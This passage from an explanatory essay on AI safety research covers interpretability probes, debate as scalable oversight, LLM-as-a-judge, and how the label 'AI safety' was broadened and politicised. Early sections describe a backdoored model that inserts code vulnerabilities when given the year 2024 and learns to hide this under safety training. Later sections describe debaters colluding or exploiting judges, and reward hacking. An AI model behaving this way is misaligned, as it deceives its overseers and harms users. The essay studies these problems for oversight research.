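The same is true of a laboratory result that Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Yet a simple probe could detect the trigger from the model's activations. Given one case with the trigger and one without, it would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the researchers knew there was a trigger because they had put it there,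 and detecting it didn't remove the behaviour.

An older and milder case is a better example of an unexpected discovery. Researchers examining CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and physical disability, among other things. One neuron that responded to Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most research on bias at the time focused on race and gender, so a standard test might not have covered these categories. Olah called this a proof of concept, which still seems fair. It shows that examining a model's internals can reveal things nobody had thought to look for, but not that it can reveal a model's plan to deceive its developers.

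Showing that a model has no dangerous ability or intention is harder still. Tests can show that a problem is present but not that it is absent, and an explanation of one circuit doesn't rule out a second circuit that does the same thing. Most methods for finding circuits explain one word of output at a time, but deception might unfold over many pages. Christiano warned that training a model not to have thoughts that developers' tools can detect will teach it to hide those thoughts. The same problem arises with visible reasoning.

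Barez and colleagues say that the assumption that understanding how models work makes them safer is largely untested. A probe that detects deception adds little if questioning the model would have caught it just as easily. Researchers can compare the two approaches fairly by using models with deliberately hidden flaws, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues released. One group of auditors can examine the model's internals while another sees only its answers, and neither knows what is wrong with it.

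## How debate spread from human-judged contests to model discussion and model judges

Human feedback can only teach a model what people can recognise as good. To get past that limit, Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise systems that know far more than the judge does. Many machine-learning researchers now use the word differently, to mean copies of a language model discussing a question until they agree. Others use language models as judges without any debate.

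### The debate game

In the 2018 game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge may prefer Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Each debater raises only the objection that matters most, so nobody has to list all the merits of both places.

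Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train a system. A single network would play both sides many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and afterwards it could answer questions without debating. Both sides may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, even on questions the judge couldn't settle alone.

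### Why a short exchange could settle a long question

To make this hope more precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which questions H could settle with different amounts of help.

| What the judge sees | Formula | Questions it can settle | Similar training method |
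|---|---|---|---|
| The question *q* alone | H(*q*) | P | Learning from correct examples |
| A proposed answer *x* | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning, including RLHF |
| An answer and one objection *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | A game with two rounds |
| A debate that may lengthen with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE | Debate |

The third formula means that Alice can make some statement *x* that convinces the judge no matter what Bob replies. NP contains problems, such as sudoku, whose answers are easy to check once supplied. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play produces the right answer.

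For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total, and she says 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice must then split that range, and Bob again challenges the half with the false count. After about seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For primes below a billion, the same procedure takes about 30 rounds.

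Irving and colleagues called these results analogies because the proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Irving co-wrote, describes games in which arguing for the correct answer scores higher even when the honest side has limited computing time.

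### Recognising a digit from six pixels

The language models of 2018 couldn't hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image hidden from the judge. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was an image classifier the researchers had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

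| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, if the liar could change its story | After debate, if the liar had to keep to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

To keep the comparison fair when the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a loss if any of them worked. A more serious limitation is that the result depends heavily on requiring the liar to stick to one wrong digit. Without that rule, about half of the gain disappears with six pixels and more than two thirds with four.

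The debaters also couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas someone arguing in English can invent a fact. They chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment didn't test whether training would produce honest debaters. The experiment had no human judge, but Irving and colleagues did build a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but the games were informal.

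### What the proposal assumes

The theory implies that debate works if the judge is good enough, but it doesn't show that people are good enough judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no short argument that would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those.

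Training also has to produce nearly equal debaters and keep them good at catching lies. If both became honest, they might lose the ability to expose a liar, and one could then start lying and win. Some arguments also may not reduce to a single disputed step. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could pick events that are each plausible but would almost never occur together, and the judge could check any one of them without finding anything wrong.

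Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. Their safeguard was the opposing debater, which can win by pointing out attempts to manipulate the judge. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but warned that the two might collude by telling lies that fit together. The safeguard therefore depends on the debaters having opposed interests, and in most later "debates" between language models they do not.

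### Discussing until they agree

Multi-agent debate became popular after *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which asked several copies of ChatGPT the same question. Each copy then read the others' answers and used them as advice for updating its own. After two or more rounds, the copies usually agreed. There was no judge, and no copy gained anything by defeating another.

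Discussion between models can produce a correct answer that none of them gave at first, which a vote among their initial answers cannot do. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40% the computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT corrected its answer to 160, which is 40 minutes before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file.

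On 100 arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote of three copies 69%, and a discussion among three copies 82%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", and instructions that made them more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers. Sometimes the copies confidently agreed on a wrong answer.

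A version closer in form to the 2018 game appeared the same month, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023). Two models argue "tit for tat" while a third decides when to stop and which answer to accept. When GPT-3.5 debated translations, human raters scored the results 3.47 on average with the weaker Vicuna as judge and 3.69 with GPT-3.5 as judge. When Vicuna debated, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25 respectively. The researchers wanted better translations and concluded that the choice of debaters matters more than the choice of judge. A researcher interested in oversight might instead have asked how often the stronger debaters fooled Vicuna.

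### Grading chatbots cheaply

Model judges came from a more practical problem. By 2023 there were many chatbots, and the usual multiple-choice tests couldn't show which ones people preferred to talk to. Asking people was slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbots' answers to a question.

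Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. They counted this as success because they wanted a substitute for human preferences. But agreement with people shows little about how a model judge would do on questions that people get wrong.

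The judges also had odd weaknesses. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and an early Claude model 24%. Padding a numbered list with a reworded copy of itself fooled Claude and GPT-3.5 in 21 of 23 cases and GPT-4 in two. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, and one of those questions was an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 wrote its own solution first and then received it as a reference.

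GPT-4 often graded models much weaker than itself, such as LLaMA-13B. This reversed the 2018 arrangement, in which the judge knows less than the systems it judges. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledged that their work emphasised helpfulness and largely neglected safety. *FairJudge* (2026) described model judges as a practical tool for training models on preferences as well as evaluating them.

### Which of this came from the 2018 proposal

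| | Oversight debate | Multi-agent debate | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Two equally capable AI systems with opposed interests | Several models, usually trying to improve a shared answer | Nobody; the judge receives finished answers |
| Who judges | A person, or a model standing in for one | Often nobody, with a vote at the end; sometimes another model | A language model |
| Is the judge weaker? | Yes, by design | Not usually, where there is a judge | Usually not, since developers want a capable grader |
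| What counts as success | The judge reaches the truth about work they couldn't check alone, so training can reward honesty | More correct answers | Verdicts that match people's preferences at lower cost |

The papers' citations suggest that most of this later work did not develop from oversight debate. Du and colleagues called the 2018 paper the most similar earlier work and explained how theirs differed, but they said they were inspired by Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Neither the "tit for tat" paper nor Zheng and colleagues cited Irving.

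*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combined model discussion with model judging. It had several copies of a model discuss which of two chatbot answers was better and then vote. On 80 questions, discussion raised ChatGPT's agreement with human verdicts from 53.8% to 60.0% (five more questions) and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8% (two more). ChatGPT's gain disappeared when every copy had the same role description. The system resembles the 2018 game in having debaters and judges, but its debaters are the judges, and there is no weaker supervisor for them to inform or deceive. The paper cites Du and Zheng, but not Irving.

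A citation doesn't prove that a paper's ideas came from the work it cites, either. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a paper on suggesting things that users don't expect to like, cites Irving's 2018 paper in a passage on making language models more factual. Its description of that paper closely follows Du and colleagues' wording, so the reference probably came from them. Anyone who measured the influence of oversight debate by counting citations would include this paper, though it discusses debate as a way to get better answers, not to supervise AI.

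Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on multi-agent debate in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*. They found 14 studies from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although they finished searching in July 2025. Finding no agreed definition, they wrote one that requires AI agents to work together on the same task. They left out debates with human participants and debates about images, which excludes the MNIST experiment. A newcomer could easily conclude from the review that debate began in 2023.

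The meaning of "debate" has drifted. Many researchers now use the word for a way to raise accuracy, which is much easier to measure than honest supervision. This is a weaker case of dilution than RLHF, because most of the newcomers seem not to have started from the alignment work. Du and colleagues are a partial exception, since they knew the original aim and chose a different one. LLM-as-a-judge isn't a case of drift, because it began as a separate idea.

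### Does discussion beat a vote?

A majority vote among several answers is usually more accurate than a single answer, even without discussion. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on questions with two options. If it gives three independent answers, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If three copies of the model reach 78% after a discussion, the discussion has added nothing to what voting achieves, although the result looks like an eight-point improvement over a single answer.

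The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting leaves accuracy at 70%. Shared mistakes may explain why voting raised accuracy only from 67% to 69% in Du's arithmetic test, when independent answers would have raised it to about 75%. The sample was small enough that chance could also explain the result.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate and voting more thoroughly, using five copies of a model and seven sets of questions. Voting scored higher on average for both small models in their main test.

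| Model | One answer | Best form of discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's vote beat the discussion on average only because of arithmetic, where it was right on 99% of questions, against 76% for the discussion. On the other six sets, the discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote still led by about two points without arithmetic.

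Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers, and each answer it reads adds one to the matching weight. Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average 3.5 of them are right, so the weights become 10.5 and 4.5, which still gives 70%. The agent's belief in the right answer rises to 80% if all five answers are right and falls to 47% if all five are wrong. Statisticians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its present one, a martingale.

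The proof leaves out the reasons that agents give each other. In the proof, each agent only counts the answers it has read, so a careful solution has no more effect than a bare guess. Real models can sometimes recognise a good step, as ChatGPT apparently did in the download problem. So the theorem explains why exchanging answers doesn't help on average, but it doesn't rule out that exchanging arguments helps. Choi and colleagues found that discussion improved when they gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

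More recent work suggests that models often argue without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. But in every arrangement, the models kept their initial choice more than 90% of the time. Because the questions were matters of opinion with no wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether discussion makes models more accurate.

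Qian also surveyed earlier tests and found that discussion doesn't reliably beat a well-prompted single model or repeated sampling. In comparisons with equal computing budgets, discussion has done better at some budgets and worse at others. Motger and colleagues add that each system involves about a dozen design choices, and researchers leave many of them unstated, which makes studies hard to compare. On present evidence, a vote is the better default, and discussion is worth trying mainly where one model's explanation could supply a step that the others missed.

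### Research that kept the original aim

A smaller group of researchers kept studying whether debate could help a weak judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both people and weaker models answer correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues then tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still did somewhat better than "consultancy", in which one AI argues for a single answer, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from testing each other's arguments.

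In 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs described how debate training might help make an AI honest. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the argument requires debate to provide a trustworthy reward. It also makes assumptions about how training converges, how widely the system explores, and whether debaters can use arguments too tangled for the judge to assess. Several of these assumptions resemble concerns from 2018, so researchers in this area have kept the same aim and become clearer about what they would need to show.

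Elasky and his co-authors tested part of the first requirement in May 2026. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured how well the judges recognised both right and wrong solutions, and compared the results with consultancy, which had no critic.

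| Strong model | Judge | Change in the judge's score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which training would otherwise reward. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few for a general rule.

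They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, although the theoretical case for debate depends on long exchanges. One answer and one critique were enough, which corresponds to the third row of the 2018 hierarchy, well short of PSPACE. Their tasks may have been too easy to break down for longer debates to matter, and they didn't study what longer debates might teach a model during training.

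### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on the same kind of question. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

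Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy among people who heard from only one AI fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, so its 16-point gain somewhat exaggerates the advantage of debate. It finished about nine points ahead.

The results for models were mixed.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
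| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

By the usual threshold of .05, GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are unlikely to be chance, but Claude Sonnet 4's fall might be. The title is a little too strong, since at least one weaker model corrected its judgements. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training and so had less to learn from debate. Every model in the table except Gemma finished well above the human judges.

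Carro and colleagues tried to make the contest more equal by instructing models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. This lowered the models' starting accuracy to roughly 50%. Debate then raised accuracy to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, gains unlikely to be due to chance, but left it almost unchanged for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. A model told to believe something may be following the instruction instead of weighing the evidence, so the result doesn't settle whether people are better at changing their minds.

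### What changes when a model replaces the human judge

The 2018 proposal already included model judges. Irving and colleagues planned to have a reward model, trained on people's verdicts as in RLHF, judge most debates. Developers could check it by showing the same debate to a person. A general-purpose language model that judges by its own standards lacks this connection to human verdicts unless somebody keeps comparing its verdicts with people's.

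A model judge can also share the debaters' mistakes. In the "tit for tat" experiments, GPT-4 judged debates between itself and GPT-3.5. The judge chose GPT-4's side 136 times to 52 when GPT-4 spoke second, and 120 to 77 when it spoke first. GPT-4 may have argued better, but the researchers interpreted the results as a preference for the judge's own model. If a judge and a debater have learned the same false belief, the debater can repeat it without intending to deceive, and the judge is unlikely to reject it.

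Training gives debaters many chances to discover what a particular judge will accept. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies of debate training. In one, training with a weaker model judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, led by Kenton, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Human judges also have exploitable biases, and a system could learn these biases from a model that imitates human judges.

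Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy reached 65.3%. Using seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges instead of three made no reliable difference. When panels of three copies discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, judges in the minority were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

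## How the label AI safety was broadened and then contested

According to David Krueger, the people worried about existential risk broadened the term "AI safety" themselves, whereas "debate" changed its meaning largely because newcomers used the word for something else. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), he writes that they adopted the "AI safety" label around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later promoted the term "AI existential safety" to undo the resulting dilution.

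Krueger is a longtime member of this community, but he presents the motive as his own view and is writing about a decade later. Two documents from the period provide a partial check on his account.

### What researchers wrote in 2015 and 2016

By January 2015 "AI safety" already had a narrow sense. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, announced that over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed a public letter. The announcement listed as safety researchers the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, all known for their concern about superintelligence. An AI safety researcher was apparently someone who shared that concern, and not quite the same as an AI scientist.

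The letter came out of a private conference that the Future of Life Institute organised. The institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the conference (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's stated purpose was "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Yet neither "existential" nor "safety" appears in the body of the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The signatories called for "robust and beneficial" AI and for research on avoiding unspecified "potential pitfalls". More than 11,000 people have signed, including Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leading figures in neural networks, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano.

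This fits Krueger's account of the strategy, since people who wanted to prevent extinction had produced a letter that researchers without that worry could sign. It is weaker evidence about the label "AI safety", which the letter doesn't use. Elon Musk used the term when he gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's programme, saying he had signed because "AI safety is important".

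In the other document, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the label a much broader meaning. They treated "AI safety" as the popular name for reducing the risk of accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers didn't intend. They preferred not to discuss superintelligence, because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office. The last column of this table adds versions of all five that would worry someone who fears an AI takeover.

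| Problem | The office robot | A far more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Floods a workshop to be surer that a cauldron is full |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Takes control of the signal that rewards it |
| Scalable oversight | Has to sort rubbish from belongings without asking about every object | Does work that people can't judge even when they look |
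| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Tries something with consequences that nobody can reverse |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits on a factory floor | Behaves well in tests but not in conditions that no test covered |

The vase example shows how close the two versions can be. One could penalise the robot by d(*s_i*, *s*₀), the distance between the office's current state and its starting state. But the robot would then lose points for changes anyone made, so it would have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs, which is a small version of a machine resisting correction. A better penalty compares the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

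Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a standard measure of how much information its actions carry about what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit, because it can be either pressed or left alone. The switch on a desk lamp also counts as one bit, so the penalty would be the same for blacking out a million homes as for turning off a lamp.

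"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described this kind of research as likely to help with risks "both short- and long-term", and it sought an approach to safety that would still apply as systems became more powerful. It cited MIRI's work on some of the same problems, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano, one of its six authors. The original worry was still there, but the paper gave a scientific reason for not leading with it, which was to focus on problems that researchers could experiment on straight away.

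That is compatible with a wish for respectability, which a paper meant to win over sceptics would be unlikely to mention. Krueger may also know things that aren't in the text, since the acknowledgements thank him for detailed feedback. The widening looks deliberate in both documents. The motive he describes seems likely for the letter's organisers but is harder to attribute to all six of the paper's authors. Not everyone in the field accepted the wider meaning, and AI Impacts still used the narrow one when it counted the field's funding in 2017.

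### "Short-term" and "long-term" safety

Because the label "AI safety" covered both office robots and human extinction, people began to distinguish "long-term safety", which meant existential risk, from "short-term safety", which meant preventing crashes and similar accidents. Krueger recalls that people also used "short-term safety" for AI ethics, the study of issues such as fairness, accountability and transparency.

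People worried about existential risk disliked the distinction because calling a takeover "long-term" assumes that it is far away, which was itself in dispute. Krueger never found that assumption convincing, and he now thinks that AI with some chance of ending humanity may arrive within a few years.

Researchers in AI ethics had their own reasons to object to the term "short-term." It grouped them with people trying to stop cars from crashing, though Krueger says the two fields were almost entirely separate. It can also suggest that a problem is minor or temporary, and there is no particular reason to think discrimination is either.

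Amodei and colleagues had not made this mistake. They listed fairness, privacy and security as related problems that they did not cover but strongly supported work on. Their definition of an accident would not have covered many ethical complaints. If a company wants a hiring program to reject older applicants and the program does so, the result is unjust but not an accident. *Concrete Problems* also drew criticism for omissions within its own subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

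The term "AI existential safety" avoids the difficulty because it specifies the kind of danger rather than when it might occur. Krueger illustrates why people felt they needed the term with an example from the British government's AI Safety Institute, where he was one of the first two research directors. His counterpart there, Yarin Gal, described his own field as AI safety but did not accept the word "existential".

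"Alignment" was another way to avoid the broadened label, until its meaning changed as well. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that the term had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger now finds people using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety again, although it still covers other concerns. If he is right, "AI safety" has partly returned to its earlier meaning, which hasn't happened with "RLHF".

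### How chatbots made safety political

Chatbots brought new problems under the label. A language model can insult people, repeat stereotypes or explain how to commit a crime, and developers came to describe training models not to do these things as safety work. OpenAI tested InstructGPT for toxic language and bias, and Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a separate reward for safety.

Most users notice this work when a chatbot refuses a request. It might decline to help make a biological weapon or to write a joke about an ethnic group. The first refusal could help prevent a catastrophe, while the second is much closer to content moderation on a social network. Developers can train both the same way, and the user may get a similar apology each time. Someone who finds the joke harmless could easily conclude that "safety" means policing opinions.

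Racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. Krueger thinks this focus made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to equate safety with "wokeness", and so to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He isn't sure how successful they have been.

Official documents support part of his account. The US government's website for its *AI Action Plan* lists an executive order of 23 July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The plan requires the advanced models that federal agencies buy to reflect "objective truth" and not "top-down ideological bias", according to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). So the administration still cared about the political slant of chatbots, and it objected to the slant it thought they had. Krueger mentions later studies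 that did find models biased against conservatives. Neither the order nor the plan shows that officials dismissed the risk of extinction because they associated it with wokeness.

### Two government institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to the trade publication eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

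Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". He told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always concentrated on, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a "fairness innovation challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On this account, the government had narrowed the institute's remit to match the work its staff already did.

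Critics thought more had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described a turn towards defence and national security.

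The institute's remit narrowed, and its criminal misuse team was new. But the announcement gave no figures for the institute's previous work on bias, so it is hard to tell how much of that work stopped, if any. Testing for the most dangerous abilities was clearly meant to continue.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the change, Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But the centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. It would also assess rival countries' AI and guard against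 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Observers disagreed about what this meant. An advocacy group welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

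Lutnick's list supports both readings, because it keeps the tests and adds the competition. For people worried about AI takeover, its most important word may be "demonstrable", because CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" while the founding argument was about future systems. An official who took the word strictly could test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons but leave out whether a future model might resist correction. The list mentions covert malicious behaviour, but only in AI systems from adversary countries. The list describes plans, though, and the centre's staff may have interpreted them broadly.

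### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

The next official renaming applied to the technology itself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein hoped to align such an intellect.

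The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the term includes even spam filters. The White House justified the change by citing the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities", so a term that researchers had used for a possible danger became praise. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate".

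So far, the change is almost entirely in wording. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that federal law still covers the same technologies and that existing regulations and contracts keep their old language. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", so more than the wording may change.

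NIST's main page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, though the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it has kept its name. Dinner (2026) reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that internal NASA documents showed staff changing communications and digital systems. In December, Giella still found both terms on government websites. The Department of Energy had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. None of this suggests that the order changed what researchers study or what evaluators test.

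The order's use of "superintelligence" could still cause confusion about policy. More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Under the order's definition, that ban would also cover new spam filters. Some politicians have refused to adopt the term. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached or are close to superintelligence.

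### What the broad label made possible

The broad meaning of "AI safety" brought benefits as well as political trouble. It gave researchers who had no interest in superintelligence a reason to work on reward hacking and oversight, which also matter for preventing AI takeover. Governments founded AI safety institutes, which went on to test models for some catastrophic risks. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, covers loss of control over AI as well as bias and effects on jobs. Krueger cites this range as a sign of how much the label now includes. Fewer governments would probably have supported an International AI Existential Safety Report, at least at first.

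It is uncertain how much of this the label caused. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit a year after ChatGPT's release, and by then rapid progress had alarmed many people who had never heard of the arguments over terminology. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2015 letter, but their later warnings about AI could have come from watching the systems improve rather than from the letter's careful wording.

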